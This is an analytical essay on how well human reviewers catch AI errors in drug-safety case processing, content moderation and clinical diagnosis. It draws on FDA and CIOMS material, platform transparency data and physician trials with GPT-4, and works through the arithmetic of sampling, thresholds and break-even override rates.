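Ball and his co-authors, most of whom worked at the FDA, describe roughly a decade of attempts to bring AI into the review of individual case safety reports (ICSRs). The agency's safety reviewers collect reports on a suspected problem, remove duplicates, and assess whether the drug probably caused each event. The reviewers were slow to accept the resulting tools, even though the developers had consulted them throughout.

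FDA reviewers eventually accepted the algorithm for detecting duplicate reports. They had been comparing reports by hand in spreadsheets, and the FDA let all of them try the algorithm on their own cases for six months. Most said they were likely or very likely to use it, and they had medium to high confidence in its output. One called it "a good second check". Another said it had found some duplicates the existing process would have missed, but that people still had to screen its suggestions.

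A reviewer can check a suggested duplicate by comparing the two reports side by side. The developers also showed which features had led the algorithm to each match, and many were the same ones that reviewers compared by hand. Reviewers who continued their own search could reject false matches and also find pairs that the software had missed. If they only checked the software's suggestions, they would lose the chance to find those missed pairs. A tool meant to save time makes this tempting, and Wu and colleagues report that such tools can reduce manual work by up to 60%.

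The reviewers, however, wanted neither of the two uses the FDA offered them for the causality software. It could rank reports so that they would read the most likely drug reactions first, or it could separate reports with enough information to assess from those without. Ranking would not save much time, since they would still have to assess every report in the series. They worried that if the software divided the reports, it would wrongly set aside an important one.

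The reviewers also objected that the algorithm relied on some features they did not use and ignored outside medical knowledge they routinely applied. They asked to see its components, not just its final answer. Ball and colleagues add that the reviewers' work requires a complete and transparent account of every case, which is hard to reconcile with a statistical prediction. Either the algorithm must perform perfectly, or people must check it so thoroughly that most of the benefit disappears.

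This account shows what reviewers said and chose, but it does not measure their accuracy. Nobody compared their decisions with and without the tools or counted how many wrong matches they approved. The explanation for their choices, drawn from a general theory of how innovations spread, also came afterwards. Even so, the reviewers' fear of losing an important report was well founded. Reviewers can disagree with a wrong recommendation on a report they have in front of them, but not with one about a report the software has set aside. Ball and colleagues nevertheless say that the FDA was applying machine learning to separate out reports that were highly unlikely to help establish causality.

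### Judging causality without a firm standard

In an earlier FDA study, three experts classified reports on a five-point scale by how likely it was that the drug had caused the event. At least two of them tended to agree. Even after the researchers reduced the scale to two groups, one for certain, probable and possible cases and the other for unlikely or unassessable cases, all three agreed on only 61% of the reports.

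With three experts and two choices, at least two experts must agree, so the other 39% of reports were two-to-one splits. In each split, only one of the three possible pairs of experts agreed. Two experts chosen at random would therefore agree on 74% of reports (61% plus a third of 39%). An AI that performed like one of these experts would disagree with another of them on about one report in four.

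A reviewer who disagrees with a tool about a duplicate can usually settle the matter by comparing the two reports. Disagreements about causality are harder to settle. Suppose a tool rates a case "possible" and the reviewer considers it "unlikely". The reviewer can reread the facts, but the tool may have used the same ones. They may differ on how to weigh a nine-day delay against the patient's heavy drinking, and no agreed rule settles that. Ball and colleagues point out that the general factors in causality assessment are well known, but that nobody has fully set out how they fit together. The reviewer therefore cannot prove which rating is correct.

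Agreement is not much more informative, because the reviewer and the tool may both be right, they may share a mistake, or the reviewer may have had no firm view and adopted the tool's answer. A majority vote would not settle the disputed 39%, just as it does not settle the borderline bone marrow cells in Gitau's example. A company can therefore count how often its reviewers overrule a causality tool, but it often cannot tell whether they caught an error or introduced one.

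Without a standard, a reviewer can ignore the tool or accept its output. The FDA's experienced reviewers mostly chose not to use it. A new employee with a long queue might find it easier to accept the output, particularly if the employer had bought the tool to shorten the queue.

A pharmacovigilance centre in Porto routinely uses a Bayesian network for this judgement. The network is a model that connects factors such as timing and other possible causes through probabilities. According to Algarvio and colleagues, it cut processing times from days to hours while maintaining "high concordance with expert judgement". A consistent method has some value even where the right answer is uncertain, because similar patients get similar assessments. But experts defined the network's structure, so some agreement with experts is to be expected. If the assessors also see its answer before giving their own,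 part of the agreement could be deference. A fairer comparison would use experts who had not seen the network's output, similar to the blinding that CIOMS recommends when people label test data.

Large language models have not removed the difficulty. Wu and colleagues used one to assess causality in a single well-documented series of cases. It agreed well with human reviewers on the clear cases, but in ambiguous ones it tended to say that causality could be judged when the reviewers had concluded that it could not. One series is a small test, but the pattern is bad for review because the model was most overconfident on the cases where a reviewer has the weakest grounds for contradicting it.

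Wu and colleagues divide the work according to how "computable" each task is. A task is computable if people can define its inputs and outputs, specify the steps in between and judge the result by reliable criteria. Checking that a report is complete, finding likely duplicates and extracting set facts come close to meeting this definition, while causality assessment does not. They conclude that people must keep the final decision, in line with joint principles from European and US regulators. That is sensible, but by their definition reviewers also have the least reliable way to check the software when it assesses causality. Human approval of the software's causality judgement is therefore better understood as a second opinion than as verification.

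### What CIOMS recommends

CIOMS published its report on 4 December 2025, after more than three years of work by regulators, companies and academics. It sets out principles and leaves the choice of tools and methods to each organisation. Its main recommendation on oversight is that the amount of human checking should depend on how much harm an error could do and how far the decision relies on the AI, which together determine the risk. An organisation might start by having people review a high share of outputs and reduce that share as the system proves reliable. If it wants to remove people from a process, it should justify this with a risk assessment.

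CIOMS suggests that basic tasks, such as coding drugs and reactions, may need very little human involvement, whereas judging whether a drug caused an event often needs a person in the loop. This makes sense for each task separately, but in the blood-pressure drug example, a coding error and a false duplicate were enough to hide a signal before anyone reached the difficult medical judgement. A company that rates coding as low risk because each mistake is small may overlook the combined effect of several mistakes on the same rare reaction.

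CIOMS also asks organisations to apply quality assurance to the human oversight itself. It acknowledges that human review does not guarantee accurate output. It warns of automation bias, especially towards software that did well in validation, and of the opposite error, in which a reviewer rejects an unexpected output that is correct. Highly accurate systems may need special monitoring, because people are more likely to miss errors that are very rare.

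CIOMS suggests training staff with simulated false positives, such as two unrelated reports that the software presents as duplicates. This would test whether reviewers reject a wrong suggestion, but not whether they make errors of omission. Testing for those would require practice cases where the software had failed to flag something, such as a serious case classified as non-serious.

Guardrails are automatic checks on a model's output that do not depend on a reader's attention. Hakim and colleagues argue in a 2025 paper that drug safety and other high-risk areas of medicine need such checks. CIOMS cites the paper in its discussion of how to limit hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models sometimes produce. A guardrail could, for instance, stop a translated report that names a drug absent from the original, and it would apply this rule as strictly to the ten-thousandth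 report as to the first. But it would miss the omission of a patient's two nights in hospital from a fluent summary unless someone had written a rule for that. Wu and colleagues also warn of such omissions, and of summaries that overstate the evidence against a drug.

CIOMS is also concerned that automation may leave companies with a smaller, less diverse and less experienced drug-safety workforce, which it compares to the effect of moving the work offshore. On the page of its *Working Group XIV*, which wrote the report, CIOMS warns that automation aimed only at efficiency and financial targets could eliminate what people contribute. A person who has read thousands of raw reports will probably find "skin discolouration" a strange code for a man who turned yellow in hospital. It is less clear how future reviewers would develop that instinct if software does the routine reading.

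### What a clean sample can show

A company that follows CIOMS's advice and gradually reduces its checks will rely on samples. Suppose it takes 300 cases at random from those its software filed as non-serious, has a person reread them, and finds no errors. This looks reassuring. But if the software were wrong in 1% of such cases, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones in a row would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

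or about 5%. By the usual 95% standard, the sample therefore cannot exclude an error rate just under 1%. A quick approximation is to divide three by the number of cases checked. The table applies it to a company that files 100,000 cases a year as non-serious.

| Cases checked without finding an error | Highest error rate still plausible | Serious cases that could be misfiled each year |
|---|---|---|
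| 100 | about 3% | about 3,000 |
| 300 | about 1% | about 1,000 |
| 1,000 | about 0.3% | about 300 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | about 100 |

These are upper limits, and the true number could be zero. They also assume that the checker who rereads the cases catches every error. If the checker misses 40% of errors, 300 checks provide only as much evidence as 180 perfect ones, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 1.7%. A company can make this correction only if it knows its checkers' miss rate, which it could estimate by adding cases with known errors to the sample and counting how many the checkers find.

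A low overall error rate can also hide a high rate in one group of reports. Suppose the software makes more errors on reports translated from one language, which make up 5% of the total. A sample of 300 would contain about 15 of them. Even if all 15 were correct, the error rate for that language could still be as high as 18%. CIOMS recommends testing subgroups separately, and checking the affected cases first whenever the system changes.

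Rare events also make the software's own test results hard to interpret. CIOMS gives the example of a database of a million reports in which 10% have a single duplicate. The database contains about 500 billion possible pairs, of which 50,000, or one in ten million, are duplicates. If the software found all of these and wrongly flagged only one in a million unrelated pairs, it would still produce about 500,000 false matches, and ten out of every eleven pairs it flagged would be wrong.

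A test on 1,000 duplicates and 1,000 unrelated pairs would almost certainly not reveal this, because it would contain too few unrelated pairs to produce a false match, and the software would appear perfect. Reviewers who then used it on the full database would spend most of their time rejecting bad suggestions, much like doctors faced with irrelevant drug alerts. Developers often have to enrich test sets with rare events to have enough to study, but CIOMS warns that precision measured on such a set will look too good.

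Measuring what the software misses is harder still. A company can estimate precision by having people check a sample of the pairs the software flagged, but finding missed duplicates requires searching the unflagged pairs, where duplicates are extremely rare. Researchers may use shortcuts to collect enough true duplicates, but these tend to find the easy ones, which makes the software's recall look better than it is. Companies are therefore likely to have good figures for the false matches their reviewers see but poor figures for missed duplicates.

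### What can be inferred from clinicians

Researchers have tested radiologists, hospital doctors and general practitioners by showing them planted errors, but apparently haven't tested drug-safety reviewers this way. A company may have run such a test without publishing it. In their plan for a review of this field, *AI for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*, Ohta, Ota and Ohta (2026) list automation bias among the risks and say that little research has examined how people address those risks. Their preliminary search found 760 records, of which 196 seemed worth reading in full, and they expect to submit their findings by the end of 2026.

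The nearest clinical parallel is probably Biro's experiment, in which primary care doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. Like drug-safety reviewers, the doctors had a fluent text to approve and the original to check it against. Some of the errors were omissions. In experiments that compared clinicians' work with and without advice, wrong advice made several kinds of clinician less accurate. Drug-safety reviewers are probably susceptible too.

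The size of the effect in Dratsch's mammography experiment may not carry over to drug safety. Sánchez cautions against applying the figures directly even to radiology practice, and there is less reason to apply them to a different profession. Drug-safety staff work with written procedures and can usually keep the source document open beside the database, which should help them. But they also process large numbers of similar cases, and most of the output they check will be correct, which makes it easy to stop looking closely.

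The FDA reviewers' scepticism about causality software is not strong evidence that they would catch its mistakes. In the wound-care experiment, clinicians' stated trust in AI made no significant difference to whether they decided correctly. Reviewers may also be sceptical of one tool and too trusting of another. If they defer, it may well be to the software that codes terms and removes duplicates, which usually gives them little reason to complain.

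An experiment could test this fairly easily. Researchers would take closed cases in which experts agreed on the facts, the codes and the seriousness, and plant errors in some of the AI's entries. One group of reviewers would check those entries while another processed the same cases unaided. Some of the planted errors should mark serious cases as non-serious, to test whether reviewers check the cases marked that way. Causality would be harder to test because the researchers would need reports with an agreed answer. They would have to leave out many ambiguous reports, where reviewers are likely to find the software's advice hardest to judge.

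## What does content moderation show about reviewing at high volume?

Drug companies are starting to let software decide which reports a person reads. Social media platforms have done this with posts for years, on a far larger scale. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, analysed 630 million records of individual moderation decisions that eight large platforms filed in the European Union for the second half of 2025.

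No published study appears to have measured how often professional moderators miss an AI's errors. In experiments, paid online workers followed wrong labels, especially when the labels came with an explanation or a confidence score. Better reviewing can't correct mistakes in the many posts that never reach a reviewer.

### How thresholds decide what a moderator sees

A platform typically runs each post through a classifier, software that estimates how likely the post is to break the rules. The software removes posts that score above a high threshold and leaves up posts that score below a low one, without human review in either case. Moderators review the posts in between.

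Suppose a platform receives a million posts, of which 10,000 break its rules, and sets its thresholds at 0.95 and 0.20.

| Classifier's score | What happens | Posts | Posts that break the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.95 | Software removes the post | 5,000 | 4,900 |
| 0.20 to 0.95 | A moderator decides | 8,000 | 3,500 |
| Below 0.20 | The post stays up | 987,000 | 1,600 |

The software alone makes 1,700 mistakes here. It removes 100 harmless posts and leaves up 1,600 that break the rules. If the moderators miss a fifth of the bad posts they review, another 700 stay up. Better training could reduce the 700, but not the 1,700, because no moderator sees those posts unless somebody complains. The platform could lower the bottom threshold to catch more of the 1,600, but its moderators would then have many more posts to read, and a smaller share of those posts would break the rules.

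An experiment at Google DeepMind shows the same limit with real data. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, used an AI to check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini model for factual errors. The AI was right 87.7% of the time. Human raters then checked the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. Their majority vote was right on 71.3% of these, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Using the human verdicts for those 280 sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

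About 205 wrong ratings remained, about 125 of them on sentences that only the AI had rated. When raters could also see web evidence that the AI had collected, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%, though some of that gain may have come from practice. Sentences nobody reviewed then accounted for three-quarters of the remaining errors. Even perfect raters could not have raised accuracy above 93.5% without reviewing more sentences.

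This kind of routing works only if the software is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. That was mostly true of Jain's AI, but it can stop being true when a classifier is used on unfamiliar text. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on Wikipedia comments and tested it on Reddit. Only 58% of the Reddit comments it scored above 0.93 were toxic, so a forum that removed them all would delete about two acceptable comments for every three toxic ones. The researchers had once run a version on a live Reddit forum, and the moderators asked them to shut it down because of the false alarms.

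Lai's team tested a way for people to decide in advance where to trust the software. They asked 240 online workers to pick keywords for which the classifier's verdicts seemed reliable. The software would then act on a comment only if it contained one of those words and the classifier judged it toxic. This matters because the classifier can mistake friendly swearing for toxicity. When one Wikipedia user swore while thanking someone for a good laugh, the classifier judged the comment toxic.

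On Wikipedia comments, the method was more precise than either the classifier alone or a rule that reported every comment containing a chosen keyword. On Reddit, it was more precise than the classifier but no more precise than the keyword rule. It took no action on comments without a chosen keyword. Lai and colleagues accepted this because volunteer moderators have little time, so avoiding false alarms is often a higher priority than finding every toxic comment.

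### What raters do when they see the AI's answer

Jain and colleagues also varied what they showed raters for sentences where the AI was unsure. Some raters saw only its search results and quotations from web pages. Others also saw its reasoning, verdict, confidence, or some combination. The researchers warned raters in several places that the information could be misleading.

When the AI was wrong, raters who saw its verdict with either a confidence score or the evidence and reasoning were less accurate than raters working alone. The verdict by itself also seemed to lower accuracy, but that difference could be due to chance. Search results and quotations together were the only form of assistance that improved accuracy when the AI was right (79.3%, against 71.3% unaided) without clearly reducing it when the AI was wrong (64.0%, against 61.5% unaided).

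In a later round, when the raters had more practice, their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer made a clear difference on the uncertain sentences, and showing raters the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate overall than working alone.

In a second experiment, with a task closer to moderation, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, had 450 people in Germany report illegal posts on a simulated social network and choose the law each post broke. One group saw a single suggested law with a short rationale. Another saw arguments for and against several laws. When the AI was wrong, 46% of the first group chose the right law, compared with 74% of the second, even though the AI gave the second group stronger arguments for the wrong law too. When the AI was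 right, the figures were 86.7% and 82.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. The second group took longer, a median of 236 seconds against 204.

These figures compare two kinds of assistance with each other, not with unaided reporting, so they don't measure how far either one lowered people's accuracy. Participants found errors hardest to catch when the AI suggested a law close to the right one, such as the ban on inciting crimes for a case of hate speech, and did better when its suggestion was irrelevant. In drug safety, suggesting "skin discolouration" for a man with jaundice would be a similarly plausible mistake.

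People can also rely too little on a good AI. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) had online participants judge whether statements were true while seeing an AI's estimate of the probability that each was true. When the AI was confident, participants would have been right more often if they had adopted its answer. They put less effort into these cases but still gave their own impressions too much weight. The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and give people the rest. Showing people the AI's estimate on the cases they were given added almost nothing.

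This fits with Jain's result. Jain's raters saw the cases on which the AI was often wrong, so following it often led to mistakes. Agarwal's participants also saw cases on which it was nearly always right, and when they departed from it on those, they were usually wrong. In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o, the AI in their experiment, people would receive far fewer cases, and people and the AI together would barely improve on the AI alone.

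Moderators often judge posts on which reasonable people disagree. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports that online workers leaned towards a language model's suggestions on a deliberately ambiguous labelling task, though specialists might do so less. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people did a factual task, checking labels that an AI had already filled in on tables of emissions data. They still showed a weak tendency to leave errors unreported, which saved them work. Those with a less favourable view of AI were more accurate, although trust in AI made no clear difference in the wound-care experiment.

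All these participants worked for a few hours at most, whereas moderators review content every day. *Power Echoes* (2026), a study of bias in moderation, describes earlier research in which heavy workloads impaired moderators' attention and judgement. It also notes that moderators may concentrate on some kinds of bad content and become less sensitive to others.

The closest thing to a field record of someone reviewing a long queue comes from advertising. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) describes a review of 120 AI-generated video adverts from a production system. Without AI flags, one reviewer marked the product as wrong in 25% of scenes in the first 20 adverts and 12% in the last 20. The median time per advert fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With AI flags, the same reviewer marked 61% of scenes at the start and 59% at the end.

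The flags may have kept the reviewer alert, or the reviewer may have just accepted them. The study had no independent record of which scenes were wrong, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations. It is also one person's work. Still, a manager who saw only the falling review times might have concluded that the reviewer was improving.

### What platforms report about their own errors

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission. The first reports in a common format cover the second half of 2025. Most show near-perfect accuracy, but accuracy is a weak measure of performance when few posts break the rules.

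Facebook, for example, reported 100% accuracy (evidently rounded), 96% precision and 52% recall. The recall figure means its software found about half of the posts it should have. If 0.5% of posts break the rules, missing half of them lowers accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point, so it still rounds to 100%.

For users' content, YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy and 0.15% recall. If both figures describe the same set of posts, about 1.1% broke the rules, and the software found one or two in every thousand of these. Software that never removed anything would have been just as accurate. YouTube may have counted only posts that software removed without human help, in which case the low recall could partly reflect how much YouTube leaves to people. For adverts, it reported recall above 99.9%.

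These are the platforms' own figures, and they depend on whose judgement counts as correct. Recall is as hard to measure here as in drug safety, because measuring it requires searching the posts the platform left up.

The reports do not reliably show how many decisions a person made either, although the European Commission says their common format makes it easy to compare the volume of decisions across platforms. Trujillo and colleagues found that the reports often conflict with the EU database, where platforms must file a record of each decision. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but labelled no decisions in the database as fully automated. Pinterest labelled 99% of its decisions there as partly automated, while its own report gave very high levels of full automation. X recorded almost no automation, yet it supposedly handled nearly every post on the day the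 post appeared. The researchers consider this implausible. As with hospital records, a field marked "human decision" is weak evidence that somebody examined the case.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Users in the EU can appeal a moderation decision to the platform that made it. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users have appealed 165 million decisions since the Digital Services Act took effect, and platforms have reversed 30% of them.

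This does not mean that 30% of all moderation decisions are wrong, because the users who appeal are not a random sample. The table shows two hypothetical platforms that decide every appeal correctly.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 20,000 (2%) | 200,000 (20%) |
| Wrong decisions that users appeal | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Correct decisions that users appeal | 14,000 | 14,000 |
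| Share of appeals reversed | 30% | 30% |

Platform B makes ten times as many mistakes as platform A, but both have the same reversal rate because wronged users on B appeal less often. Only 3% of them appeal, compared with 30% on A, perhaps because B's appeal form is hard to find. To detect the difference in mistakes, someone would have to re-examine a random sample of decisions, including those nobody appealed.

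Platforms have reversed almost 50 million of their decisions. If most of those reversals were right, that number is a rough minimum for the platforms' mistakes, which makes it more informative than the reversal rate in this respect.

Users can also take disputes to independent bodies outside the courts. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* points out that the bodies started at different times and report on different periods, which makes their results hard to combine.

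One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, judges whether a platform followed its own rules. In December 2025, a Czech photographer complained to the centre that Facebook had removed an artistic nude photo, although the nipples were blurred as Meta's rules require. The centre disagreed with the removal, and Meta restored the photo in March 2026.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026. Where the centre could see the content, it disagreed with the platform in 1,714 of 2,907 decisions, or 59%. The figure was 52% for posts the platform had removed and 63% for posts it had left up. In another 7,378 decisions, the platform did not supply the content, and the centre found for the user by default. Counting these as disagreements would raise the overall figure from 59% to 88%, although the centre had not seen most of the content.

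The 59% also has a selection problem, because most of the defaults concerned suspended accounts, and the centre disagreed with the platform in only 35% of the few suspension cases it could examine. None of these rates separates software's mistakes from moderators' mistakes, so they can't be used to calculate a miss rate for human review.

### Which findings carry over to medicine and drug safety

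Content moderation is more like drug safety work than like most clinical work. In both, staff work through long queues in which serious cases are rare, and their employers want them to work quickly. A radiologist also works under time pressure, but usually has a whole scan to examine and a patient who may return if something is wrong.

The effect of thresholds applies fully to drug safety because it depends on arithmetic, not on who does the reviewing. Lai's Reddit result is a warning that a company's old thresholds may not work when it starts receiving reports from a new country or in a new language.

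The experiments on AI labels are a weaker guide. Most participants were online workers with little training, whereas clinicians and safety reviewers know their subject. Such knowledge helps, but radiologists and hospital doctors followed wrong advice too. Moehring, one of Agarwal's co-authors, has studied both fact-checkers and radiologists, and *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2025) reports that giving them AI produced disappointing results in each case. The effect probably has the same direction among clinicians and safety reviewers, but not the same size.

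In drug safety, content moderation is a better guide to errors in causality assessment than to errors in checking a date or a dose against a nurse's email. This is because whether a drug caused a reaction is often as open to argument as whether a post is hate speech.

An organisation should consider how much harm an error could do when it sets its thresholds. Volunteer moderators can reasonably save time by ignoring a rude comment because it contains no chosen keyword, but ignoring a report of liver failure for a similar reason could leave other patients at risk. A drug company therefore has more reason to send low-scoring cases to a person, even if nearly all of them turn out to be harmless.

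The company also gets less outside help in finding its errors. The Czech photographer could see that the picture was gone, and users can report a hateful post that software has passed. The man with jaundice has no such opportunity, so the company has to check random samples itself. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) recommends checking samples of each kind of task separately before anyone stops reviewing it.

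The lesson about reversal rates applies directly to AI-assisted insurance denials, including those in Medicare's WISeR programme, because patients can appeal them. A high reversal rate could mean that clinicians sign off on many wrong denials, or that patients appeal only when they have a strong case. A low rate would not show that clinicians review well, since sick patients may give up before appealing. Appeals also don't reveal wrong approvals.

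## When does human review make a correct AI answer worse?

Review lowers accuracy when reviewers introduce more errors than they correct. This becomes more likely as an AI improves, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers that reviewers could change to wrong ones. In a trial with 50 US doctors, GPT-4 working alone scored well above the doctors, including those who could consult it. In another experiment, radiologists saw predictions from an AI that was more accurate than most of them, but on average their performance didn't improve. Results like these are the main argument for removing human review from some decisions. But the doctors in the trial worked from written summaries, which doctors don't start with when they see real patients.

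### The break-even condition

Without review, the share of wrong decisions is the AI's error rate, *e*. With a miss rate of *m* and a false override rate of *f*, the review formula shows that review helps only if

*e* × *m* + (1 − *e*) × *f* < *e*

or, after subtracting *e* × *m* from both sides,

(1 − *e*) × *f* < *e* × (1 − *m*)

The left side is the share of outputs that the reviewer spoils, and the right side is the share that the reviewer repairs. Dividing by (1 − *e*) gives the false override rate at which the two cancel out:

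*f* = *e* × (1 − *m*) / (1 − *e*)

Suppose an AI is wrong 10% of the time and a reviewer catches half of its errors. In 1,000 outputs, the reviewer corrects 50 errors, so review lowers overall accuracy if the reviewer also spoils more than 50 of the 900 correct outputs, or 5.6%. If the AI is wrong only 1% of the time, the reviewer corrects five errors, and review lowers accuracy if the reviewer spoils more than five of the 990 correct outputs, or about 0.5%.

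| AI's error rate | Break-even *f* if the reviewer catches 80% of errors | If the reviewer catches 50% | If the reviewer catches a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34% | 21% | 14% |
| 10% | 8.9% | 5.6% | 3.7% |
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

A doctor who wrongly overrules only one correct output in 100 would improve on the AI in the first two rows. In the third row, she would add more errors than she removes, even if she caught 80% of the AI's mistakes. Reviewers also failed with a much weaker AI in the first block of the heart-sound experiment, where the AI was wrong in 10% of cases.

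The condition counts every error equally. If correcting an AI error prevents *k* times as much harm as overriding a correct answer causes, the acceptable limit on the false override rate is *k* times higher. Suppose an AI clears 10,000 chest X-rays as normal and is wrong about 20 of them. A radiologist who rereads them all finds ten of the 20 but also sends 1% of the healthy people, about 100, for an unnecessary scan. Review adds about 90 errors overall, but it is still worthwhile if finding one missed disease matters more than sparing ten people a scan.

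### Fifty doctors and a model that did better alone

Goh and colleagues compared doctors with and without GPT-4 in late 2023. Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six written cases, which were based on real patients and had never been made public. The doctors listed diagnoses, findings for and against them, and next steps, as the Lahore doctors later did.

The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. The researchers also ran GPT-4 alone on the cases three times. Its median score was 92%, and after adjustment it scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it (95% confidence interval 2 to 30).

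Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure why the model's advantage disappeared when doctors used it. Some doctors probably ignored correct advice. They may have stuck to their first impressions or asked poor questions. The researchers had refined their own prompt and supplied the whole case, whereas the doctors had no training in prompting. A doctor who asked GPT-4 one narrow question never saw the answer that scored 92%, and so could not have ignored it. Lack of interest is a less likely explanation, since all 22 doctors whose chat transcripts survived had used the model.

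The scoring may also have favoured GPT-4. Missing answers earned no points, and a language model readily answers every part, while a doctor short of time may leave out a finding they noticed. The trial shows that giving doctors access to a good model is not enough to make them as accurate as the model, but it does not provide a false override rate.

### When the doctor has to gather the facts

Clinicians had prepared the written cases, so someone had already questioned and examined the patient and chosen which facts to include. Goh and colleagues warn that their result does not justify letting a model diagnose without a doctor, partly because the cases did not test interviewing or data collection.

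The copilot study in Madrid is closer to practice because the software had only the live conversation to work from. In an exploratory comparison, Cusacovich and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between the copilot and the doctors, whether or not the doctors could see its suggestions. The study was small enough to have missed a sizeable advantage for either the copilot or the doctors, but GPT-4's clear lead on written cases did not reappear when the facts had to come from a conversation. The copilot also depended on the doctors' questions, so it was not really working alone.

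By the study's rough count, the copilot's visible suggestion was right in 89 of 140 consultations, but the doctors put a different diagnosis first in 16 of those. The doctors' first diagnosis was right in 79 of the 140, and in 73 of those it matched a correct suggestion, so the doctor was right and the copilot wrong in about six. As reviewers, the doctors corrected about six of the copilot's errors but replaced 16 of its correct answers, which raised the number of wrong answers from 51 to 61. This count may overstate the copilot's accuracy relative to the doctors', because the copilot could rate several diagnoses as highly likely while the doctor could put only one first.

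The doctors who did worst without the copilot gained the most from it. Accuracy rose by about 35 points in the weakest quarter of doctors and showed no clear change in the strongest quarter. Chance may explain some of this pattern, as it may for the easiest cases.

### Doctors who took the advice

Other doctors have changed their answers readily. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 US physicians a video of an actor playing a patient with possible heart trouble. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman. The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions, and after each answer they read GPT-4's advice or asked it their own questions, and could then change their answer. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among those who saw the white man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw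 the Black woman.

Many of the gains came on the most urgent question. At first, only 12% of the physicians chose to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department, while 62% wanted a stress test within two or three days and 26% would have seen the patient again in a week.

These physicians had advice on the exact question they were answering and an explicit chance to change their answer, which probably explains much of the difference from the 2024 trial. They also had more room to improve. But the study used a single case, and the researchers randomised the patient's appearance rather than access to AI. No group reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the gain could come from taking a second look.

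The study also did not test whether the physicians would have rejected bad advice. When the researchers gave ChatGPT the same case in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test. Most of the physicians had wrongly chosen that test at first, so this advice would have reinforced their mistake.

Later trials found more benefit from AI assistance than the first one did, but they don't clearly show that physician review improves the AI's answers. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* tested 92 physicians on five cases about treatment and other decisions that follow a diagnosis. Goh and colleagues report that GPT-4 improved the physicians' performance, but that physicians with GPT-4 did no better than GPT-4 alone. *From Tool to Teammate* followed up on the puzzling result of the 2024 trial by testing a version of GPT-4 customised to work through a case with a clinician.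 In Cusacovich and colleagues' interpretation, the recent evidence suggests that gains depend more on training or collaborative ways of working than on access alone.

All of these trials used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are far behind the leading models of 2026. Even the Madrid study, published in September 2026, took place in the spring of 2025. With a more accurate model, review would help only if doctors wrongly overrode the model far less often.

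### What hundreds of experiments have in common

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They reported differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the number of standard deviations between two average scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

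When people were better than the AI, combining the two produced better results than either alone (0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). People made the final decision in more than 95% of these systems, so the second result shows what usually happened when they did so with an AI that was better than they were.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same design and an AI with 73% accuracy on different tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. On bird photographs, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. The difference may be because people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

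Many of the participants were online workers or students, so the result may not hold for every kind of clinical work. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a 2026 reanalysis of the same studies, also notes that most of the experiments gave participants no feedback on whether their answers were right, so they had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better in the studies that gave feedback. The average therefore looks too pessimistic for clinicians who soon learn how their patients fared, but less so for drug-safety reviewers, who seldom find out.

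Generative AI has not removed the shortfall. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 newer papers. People with generative AI again did better than people alone (0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the two working alone (−0.35). The uncertainty range overlaps with that of the earlier estimate, so the result doesn't show that the problem has grown. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, and the agents may have made errors in the others.

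### How radiologists weigh a prediction

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of why reviewers fail to benefit from good AI advice. In the study, 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. Most chest diseases have no definitive test, so the researchers treated the pooled judgement of five chest specialists as the correct answer.

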